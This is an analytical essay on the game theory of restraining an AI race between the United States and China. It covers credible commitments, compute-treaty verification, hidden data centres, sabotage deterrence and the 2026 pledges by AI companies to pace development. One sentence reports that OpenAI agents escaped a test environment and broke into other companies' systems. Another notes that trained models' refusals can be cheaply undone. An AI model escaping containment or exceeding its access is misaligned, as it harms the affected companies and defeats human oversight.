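| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | At once | It still pays | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment | Later, often in stages | It still pays | Keeping account of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers the cost | Investing in AI that people can interpret |

Patell and Guest prove that sunk and instalment costs cannot distinguish an aggressive leader from a restrained one, because any such cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained one first. This holds even if the aggressive leader hates to leave its advantage unused.

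The other two kinds can make both types keep the promise if they would lose at least as much by breaking it as they would gain from domination. They can reveal a leader's type only if, in addition, an aggressive leader would rather fight early than stay restrained.

CSET's examples still have some value despite these results. Test facilities, for instance, may be good evidence in a dispute about safety standards, where a dishonest government has less to gain. But a government that wanted to dominate the world would build them too, because it would need its systems to work.

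### Promises that outlast the balance of power

A *commitment problem* arises when a state benefits from making a promise but will later have no reason to keep it. Better information about what the current government wants does not solve this problem.

Patell and Guest think a state may struggle to make a promise of restraint credible, partly because of a *power shift*. A penalty that would deter the United States today might mean little to it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Leaders usually tie their hands through *audience costs*, the damage they suffer when people see them break their word. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and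 Guest think some penalty would remain, since the United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make a promise credible by itself.

The other cause is the *type shift*. Leaders change, and so can the aims of the same leader once domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival will accept. It will refrain from attacking only if

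chance that the leading state becomes aggressive ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of being dominated.

If war would do a rival 10 units of harm and being dominated would do it 1,000, the rival will accept at most a 1 per cent risk of being dominated before it prefers war. Few governments could be 99 per cent sure of what another country will want in ten years.

The calculation assumes that an aggressive successor would break the promise, but a large enough penalty would deter it from doing so. A change of leaders therefore does the most damage to assurances that show only what the present government wants. A penalty would still deter the new leaders unless they valued domination more than what they would lose through the penalty.

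### Taking away the option

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which make domination very difficult or impossible. For example, a state could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other states, or that refuse to use those abilities whatever their operators ask. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would not need to fear a change of government in that state.

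A state cannot easily guarantee that its AI systems will obey restrictions. Developers cannot yet build systems that reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone who has the trained model can cheaply undo its refusals. A rival would need to inspect the known systems and also rule out secret ones. Even a system that obeyed the rules could make a scientific discovery that people turned into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the restrictions. Extending the guarantee to all successors would mean fixing part of their behaviour indefinitely, which would be dangerous if the developers had made a mistake or if someone used the same method to make worse principles permanent.

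Patell and Guest propose weaker measures that the United States could begin now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its *model specifications*, the documents that define how a developer wants an AI system to behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over surprise attacks and covert operations.

The details of such laws would matter greatly. One earlier bill would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition could exclude an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

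None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might reassure a rival. They call three stronger mechanisms speculative and consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it did not control, use them remotely, and risk their seizure or destruction if it attacked.
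- **Active shields.** These are weapons built so that they can be used only in response to an attack. They would have to make up much of the country's arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had happened.
- **Automatic degradation.** If the United States struck first, a mechanism would disable some of its own assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres.

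Escrow is the easiest option to picture, but nobody knows how much would have to be at stake. An amount that seems huge today could be trivial to a country with such powerful AI. That country might also be able to take the chips back by force. The third party could reduce that risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack, because the United States would then have to strike two targets at once.

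Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for automatic punishment. Under the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China rejected the result. In that case strong states were punishing a weaker one, whereas a mechanism to restrain the holder of a decisive advantage would have to work against the strongest state.

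### Signals that go wrong

Even an honest signal that requires sacrifice can fail if the other side misreads it. CSET gives the example of American statements about "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy. These statements express a real commitment, but they can alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

Companies also send signals that their governments do not intend. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. If an American official called for restraint in the same week that an American company announced a race to superintelligence, Chinese leaders might reasonably wonder which to believe. CSET suggests that governments run exercises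 on such situations and talk with their rivals about what particular signals mean.

A measure meant to reassure a rival can alarm it instead. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to think that such weapons were nearly finished. The rival could then speed up its own programme or consider attacking before the weapons were ready.

### How much reassurance is enough

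The strongest reason to doubt all these assurances is that a government's present goodwill cannot bind its successors. Patell and Guest accept that the measures they describe would probably not fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain, and wants to use, a decisive advantage. They reply that real rivals are much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

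An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose again that being dominated would be 100 times as bad for the rival as a war, so it will accept a 1 per cent risk of domination rather than attack. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, there is a 6 per cent chance that the United States gets the advantage. The rival can then hold off even if it sees a chance of about 17 per cent that the United States would use the advantage against it. Because nuclear war would be so destructive, the chance it would tolerate could be much higher. If a war were half as bad as being dominated, the rival would not attack even if it were certain that the United States would use the advantage against it.

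This is a good answer to the fear of a preventive war, which is Patell and Guest's subject. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a race, because speeding up an AI programme would harm a rival far less than starting a war. If racing meant a loss of 1 for the rival instead of 10, and protected it equally well, the rival would hold back only if it thought the chance of American aggression was below about 1.7 per cent. A rival could therefore trust the United States enough not to attack it, but still race.

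## Agreements that can hold while intentions stay uncertain

A state that distrusts its rival can still hold back if it would discover a secret AI programme early enough to respond. Verification, or checking whether each side keeps to an agreement, can provide this warning. It doesn't reveal what a rival wants, but a state that would catch cheating quickly has time to respond if it has misjudged its rival's intentions.

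In the example with states A and B, A holds back only if it is at least 36 per cent confident in B, and B only if it is at least 96 per cent confident in A. A state that holds back alone loses more than if it had raced too. Suppose inspectors would expose a secret programme early enough for the other state to join the race after suffering only a tenth of that extra loss. A's threshold would then fall to about 5 per cent and B's to about 72 per cent.

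A could now sign an agreement with a rival it expected to cheat. B would still be wary, but inspecting B's own sites would do more to make B hold back than inspecting A's. If its sites were inspected, B could expect little from cheating except a mutual race, so its threshold would fall to 30 per cent even if it could not inspect A. If both sides were inspected, the thresholds would be about 3 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B.

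### How quickly a state must catch cheating

Verification can even restrain a state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, which would race if it had to choose once and for all. Suppose that in each period a state gets *R* if both hold back, *T* if it cheats undetected and *P* if both race, with *T* the highest and *P* the lowest. The discount factor δ measures patience: a payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. If the rival discovers cheating after *L* periods and then races forever, the cheat gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* from then on. Cheating does not pay if

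δ^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With *T* at 4, *R* at 3, *P* at 2 and δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the rival must discover cheating within six periods. If *T* is 8, the right-hand side is 0.83 and the rival must discover cheating within one period. With more patience (δ at 0.99), these limits rise to 68 and 18 periods. A leader who expects to leave office soon may have a much lower δ.

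This threat fails if the cheating state gains a decisive strategic advantage before its rival finds out, because the cheating state then never has to accept *P*. It gets at least *T* forever, which is better than *R* no matter how patient it is.

If monitoring can fail, it must still be very reliable to deter cheating. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and *T* is 4, and that a cheat who escapes detection in the first period wins permanently. To make cheating unprofitable, monitoring must catch at least 85 per cent of attempts if winning is worth 8 per period, and more than 99 per cent if it is worth 100. Similarly, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks argues that some nuclear agreements rest on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

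### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on computer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to check for them. Inspectors would instead check that nobody was using chips for a large training run, which builds a model by feeding it huge amounts of data.

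Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect new chips to be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

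Inspectors at a known data centre need to find out what the chips are doing without stealing the owner's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six methods:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
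- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The sensors, for example, would show roughly how much computing a site had done. Inspectors could rerun parts of the owner's declared work and check whether the declared work accounted for the total. Each method is meant to be sufficient alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

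Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites, mainly because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power would enforce a treaty, but it would also stop all the harmless work on the same chips. Better monitoring technology would therefore reduce what states give up by joining an agreement, as well as make the agreement harder to break.

#### Small sites and better algorithms

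Hidden data centres are the weak point of such agreements. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but the ownership of the other 4.5 million or so is less certain. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

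Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would take about two months to perform the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training the largest systems of 2026 takes far more computing. Inspectors could therefore police a limit set near today's largest training runs much better than one meant to prevent every run on the scale of GPT-4.

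The second kind of limit may become necessary if developers find ways to build dangerous systems with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as this happens, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100s under the sea, but would find it much easier to hide them in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

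Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips. A researcher can work out how to halve the computing a model needs without building anything a satellite could see, and then copy the result onto a laptop. If a treaty limited training runs but allowed research, both sides could collect such improvements for years. Either could then break out faster than when the treaty began, leaving the other less time to respond.

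### When inspection exposes a weakness

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to check each other's arms more thoroughly because inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or outbuild the state it inspected. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

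In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other watches it. An agreement without inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose if the agreement ends, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

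Suppose δ is 0.99, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, that minimum rises to 44 per cent. A state that can cheat faster must therefore accept closer monitoring, which spies and satellites may not provide.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, even if cheating could quickly produce a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, breaking an agreement would start the same race, with the same warning, as if there had been no agreement. This is less reassuring for AI because a state that had disbanded its research teams and sold its chips would restart from further behind than if it had never signed. The result is most relevant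 to an agreement that lets both sides stay equally ready to resume.

#### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq shows how a state can look guilty when it is protecting itself. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

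Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so a limit on bombers would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

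The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

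These cases support the theory, but they do not show how often the trade-off prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of military spending over two centuries. That figure includes money that states would have spent for other reasons.

A large data centre is like a battleship in its size and long construction time, but it may hold military software, trade secrets and models that a rival would like to steal. Baker and colleagues' monitoring devices are meant to work like the missile sensor, reporting only whether the owner has broken the rules. Both sides would need to be sure that the devices did nothing else.

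Secrecy is especially valuable for cyber weapons, because a rival that sees one can build a defence against it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that international nuclear inspections mostly apply to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. The paper also found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones, and the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union then broke, had no inspections.

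A change of government can undermine a promise, but it may also give adversaries a chance to reach an agreement. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

### Why faster monitoring can backfire

A state that stops developing AI also needs its rival to notice, since the rival may be waiting for proof before it stops too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each firm can stop but cannot restart, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

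If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen, because it knows that its rival would see it stop there and do the same. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the danger of its rival's work. It can then be an equilibrium for both firms to race forever.

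Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a committed racer that will never stop. Two firms that would like to stop can do so in two ways, and faster monitoring affects each differently:

- **One firm stops first and the other follows.** Faster monitoring helps, because the firm that goes first gets its answer sooner.
- **Both stop on an agreed date.** Faster monitoring can hurt, because each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, and a short wait costs little.

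In one of their examples, a race is so dangerous that even slight trust can be enough. In the results below, each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. A delay of 1 equals the average time before a race ends in disaster.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result if both firms are willing to stop |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | They may both stop at once or race forever |
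| 0.56 to 2.3 | They always race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | They may stop, because going first can be worthwhile |

A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop, and a larger improvement is then needed to make stopping possible again. Even with immediate detection, the theory guarantees only that the chance of racing forever is at most about 30 per cent.

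This danger arises only if stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down and speed up again, the only effect of a longer delay is to make restraint harder. Most measures in an AI treaty would be reversible. A government that pauses training can restart it, for example, though it could not quickly replace chips that had been destroyed. Two states that distrust each other would therefore do better to begin with a pause and postpone permanent steps until they can confirm each other's compliance very quickly.

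The model also assumes that the danger disappears once both firms stop. If existing systems remained dangerous, a uniformly higher level of risk would make the firms race for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that needs neither trust nor a treaty. They argue that a state close to dominating the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the leading powers' position because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh report that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how threats against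 data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Such a threat could deter a state that expects to win before its rival could catch up. If spies noticed a bid for dominance 95 per cent of the time, and sabotage then stopped it 90 per cent of the time, the bid would fail about 86 per cent of the time. In the repeated game above, this would be just enough to deter a state from cheating if winning were worth 8 per period, but not if it were worth 100.

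The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a real bid for dominance or attack because of a false alarm. Although the threat of attack does not require trust, it depends on much of the information that inspectors would struggle to get. It also gives a state a reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

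Another problem is deciding when to attack. A state that considers domination 100 times as bad as a war would attack once the risk of domination passed 1 per cent. This makes its threat believable, but at that level of risk, 99 out of 100 such wars would be unnecessary. If it considered war half as bad as domination, it would wait until the risk passed 50 per cent, by which time it might be too late. Limited cyberattacks would be easier to threaten because they are less likely to start a war, but the target might recover from them within weeks.

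Deterrence has failed if a state has to carry out its threat, as losing teams sometimes did in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' role-playing games. Inspections could make this less likely by giving a worried government more reliable information than rumours.

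## More than two states, and the companies within them

A pact between the United States and China would leave every other government free to race. It would also have to control the companies that build the most advanced systems, since neither government builds them itself.

### When each state waits for the others

When there are many states, each may be willing to hold back, but only after enough others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices of this kind, with riots as the main example. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will, unlike the trust threshold, which is a probability.

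Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the riot would end with one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The same can happen to a treaty. Suppose five states would join once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others had joined, respectively. The first joins unprompted, and the others follow in turn. If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only the first state joins, because each of the other four is waiting for at least two others to join.

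| Thresholds of the five states | Average threshold | States that join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The states in the last row are the most willing on average, but none of them will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that everyone in a group of n members joins if and only if, for every whole number k from 0 to n − 1, more than k members have a threshold of k or less. The second row fails at k = 1, because only one state has a threshold of 1 or less.

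Granovetter warns against inferring people's preferences from the outcome. If one state signs the treaty and four stay out, the four did not necessarily oppose it. The mathematics resembles that of the spiral, where a gap in the distribution of preferences stopped fear from spreading, but here such a gap does harm because it stops restraint from spreading.

Macy and Evtushenko find that a little random behaviour makes the result less fragile, because somebody occasionally acts early and fills the gap. The effect grows with the size of the group, so the few states with advanced AI programmes can't rely on it.

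### Waiting for enough ratifications

If all five states in the second row were already members, each would have four partners and none would want to leave. Schelling showed that such groups can have several equilibria, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, while Granovetter looked for the one a group reaches if nobody has acted at the start.

A treaty can move states to the better equilibrium by not taking effect until enough of them have ratified it, or given their final legal consent. Suppose it takes effect after three ratifications. A state with a threshold of 2 can then ratify safely, because the treaty won't bind it until it also binds at least two others. The states with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 ratify, the treaty takes effect, and the other two follow. Requiring only two ratifications would not work, because it could leave a state that wanted two partners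 with just one.

Requiring more ratifications protects reluctant states but makes the treaty easier to block. If all five had to ratify, one state committed to racing could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it still has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

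The clause removes the risk of joining early, but a state can still ratify the treaty and then race in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect only after 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Although this meant that no government had to take on its duties alone, the Soviet Union violated it.

Cheating can also make an agreement unravel. If the state with a threshold of 4 is found cheating, the other four stay because each still has three partners. If one of the states with a threshold of 2 is found cheating, the most reluctant state leaves, then the next most reluctant, until only the state with a threshold of 0 still holds back. The treaty therefore depends most on the members that seemed keenest to join, and a state committed to racing has good reason to seem keen.

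In practice, a government would care much more about whether the United States and China had joined than about whether any other two states had. An AI treaty could require both to ratify it before it takes effect.

### Developers with unequal connections

Developers also differ in how many rivals they compete with. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of up to about 1,000 developers, each racing against its neighbours in a network. A developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe developers are faster but risk losing all their winnings in a disaster. After each round, one developer compares its total earnings with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour. It is most likely to do so if the neighbour earned much more.

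Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and one large prize matters more than any income along the way. When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would do better if all developers were safe, but unsafe development spreads when every developer competes with every other. The model's payoffs put two developers in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk is between 33 and about 67 per cent, and in a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold above 50 per cent when it is between about 67 and 78 per cent.

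Putting the developers on a square grid, where each had four rivals, changed almost nothing. In *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development became much rarer but did not disappear. The hubs tended to be safe, and others copied them. Unsafe development fell further when the researchers made the best-connected developers permanently safe.

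In longer races, where regular income matters more than the final prize, the hubs preferred unsafe development. Even so, making just the largest hub always develop safely was usually enough to make the whole population do the same. When the risk was low, this also gave up worthwhile progress.

The result suggests that regulators with limited influence should start with the best-connected developers. But the advantage of unequal networks almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, so the best-connected developers seem to lead because they collect winnings from many races at once, not because they have many contacts. The model also requires a large population of developers that copy successful ones, whereas only a handful of companies lead in AI. It also leaves out the harm that one developer's accident could do to everyone else, since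 a disaster in the model hurts only unsafe developers.

### How a government's preference forms at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose support it needs. Putnam defined a government's *win-set* as the agreements that could win enough support at home. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

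Suppose the United States and China are negotiating the length of a joint pause in training the largest AI systems. The American president could win support at home for a pause of up to six months, and Chinese leaders could win support for one of three to twelve months. The two countries could then agree on a pause of three to six months. If lobbying cut the American limit to two months, no deal would be possible, even though neither country's leaders had changed their minds.

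The test-ban treaty failed in this way in the United States. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and only 48 senators voted for it in 1999. Putnam called it *involuntary defection* when a government cannot deliver what it agreed to because it lacks support at home. A foreign rival may struggle to distinguish this from bad faith.

Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their domestic limits. A negotiator who claims that the legislature will accept only two months may get better terms than one who admits it would accept six. Foreign governments know this, so they may disbelieve such claims even when they are true.

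A state's type is therefore partly the result of a domestic contest that may be unresolved. In September 2026, while the federal government opposed any slowdown, state lawmakers urged the leading companies to slow down together. The lawmakers, who had sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). State lawmakers can't sign a treaty, but they can change what companies do. China's leaders also have to balance ministries, provinces and companies, but mostly in private, so foreigners can see even less of the process.

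### What the companies said in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

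One of them, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in a Stag Hunt because wanting restraint privately isn't enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an early count by company, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The percentages are rough because the count took employee numbers from LinkedIn, and they are weak evidence of what the other employees want.

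Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if they slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. This description fits both a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does not show which game the companies are in.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises:

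- outside evaluators with employee-level access to each company;
- coordination on safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination between countries, including authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. It promised the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

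Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their actual promises were much narrower. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but he pledged to match only Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote just "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path but that details remained to be settled, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

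Some technology leaders, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei and Altman also differed over antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wanted an exemption so that companies could coordinate, while Altman said they could start without one. Both could be right, because a company can let evaluators in without an agreement with its rivals, but a joint limit on development speed might look like collusion.

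### Five factors for cooperation

In 2019, well before these pledges, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is trust that others will cooperate. The other four are payoffs, which determine how much trust a developer needs. For a numerical example, suppose that a company values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a mutual race at 4 and holding back alone at 0. Its trust threshold is 67 per cent. The last column shows the threshold after each payoff changes by 1 in the helpful direction:

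| Factor | What changes | New trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident in its rivals | Still 67% |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 57% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 60% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 57% |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worse | 60% |

The September pledges mainly affect the first factor. Evaluators could give each company better evidence of what its rivals are doing if they published their findings and checked how fast each company was developing AI, as well as how safely. Askell and colleagues describe "positive spirals of trust", in which one company's trust earns another's, and Altman's reply to Amodei could be the start of one. But the reply is weak as a costly signal, because a company could admit evaluators and keep racing.

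The July signatories complained mainly that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Evaluators do not reduce that loss, and investors may increase it. Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering, and a company preparing to sell shares has more to lose by falling behind. By contrast, Altman ruled out an OpenAI offering in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

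The pledges also did not reduce the advantage of racing while others hold back. Askell and colleagues expect this advantage to be greatest when the leaders are close together. But the shared downside became more vivid in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

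Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary inspection works better when a government backs it. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a self-regulation programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can punish companies that ignore it.

Governments need such powers over their companies to make credible promises to each other. If a country had five leading companies, and each were 90 per cent likely to respect a limit independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be 59 per cent. That would be enough for state A in the earlier example, which needed 36 per cent confidence in its rival. State B needed 96 per cent, so each company would have to be more than 99 per cent likely to respect the limit. A law that bound all five companies and carried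 real penalties would make the country's promise more credible than five separate pledges would.

### Whether rivals read companies as the state

Besides the Chinese military researchers' reaction to AlphaGo, Patell and Guest give other reasons in *Demonstrating Restraint* why a rival might not distinguish American companies from their government. The government can buy what the companies build, and has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. It may also become more closely involved with them.

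According to Fortune (2026), by mid-2026 Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. A foreign observer who saw only that a release was late could not tell whether the company was being careful or the government had intervened.

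If Chinese leaders do see the companies as part of the state, the companies' calls for pacing might reassure them, but could also look like a plan to preserve an American lead. Amodei's second step would begin with companies in democratic countries. Only days before the July letter, he had warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Either a front-runner guarding its lead or a conditional cooperator that distrusted China could say all of this.

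Americans can make the same mistake about China. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, it may be competing with other Chinese companies. Yet Axios reports that American companies and policymakers worry about losing their lead as China's openly released models catch up. If Washington treats each release as a move by the Chinese government, competition among Chinese companies could push the United States to race even if Beijing wanted to hold back.
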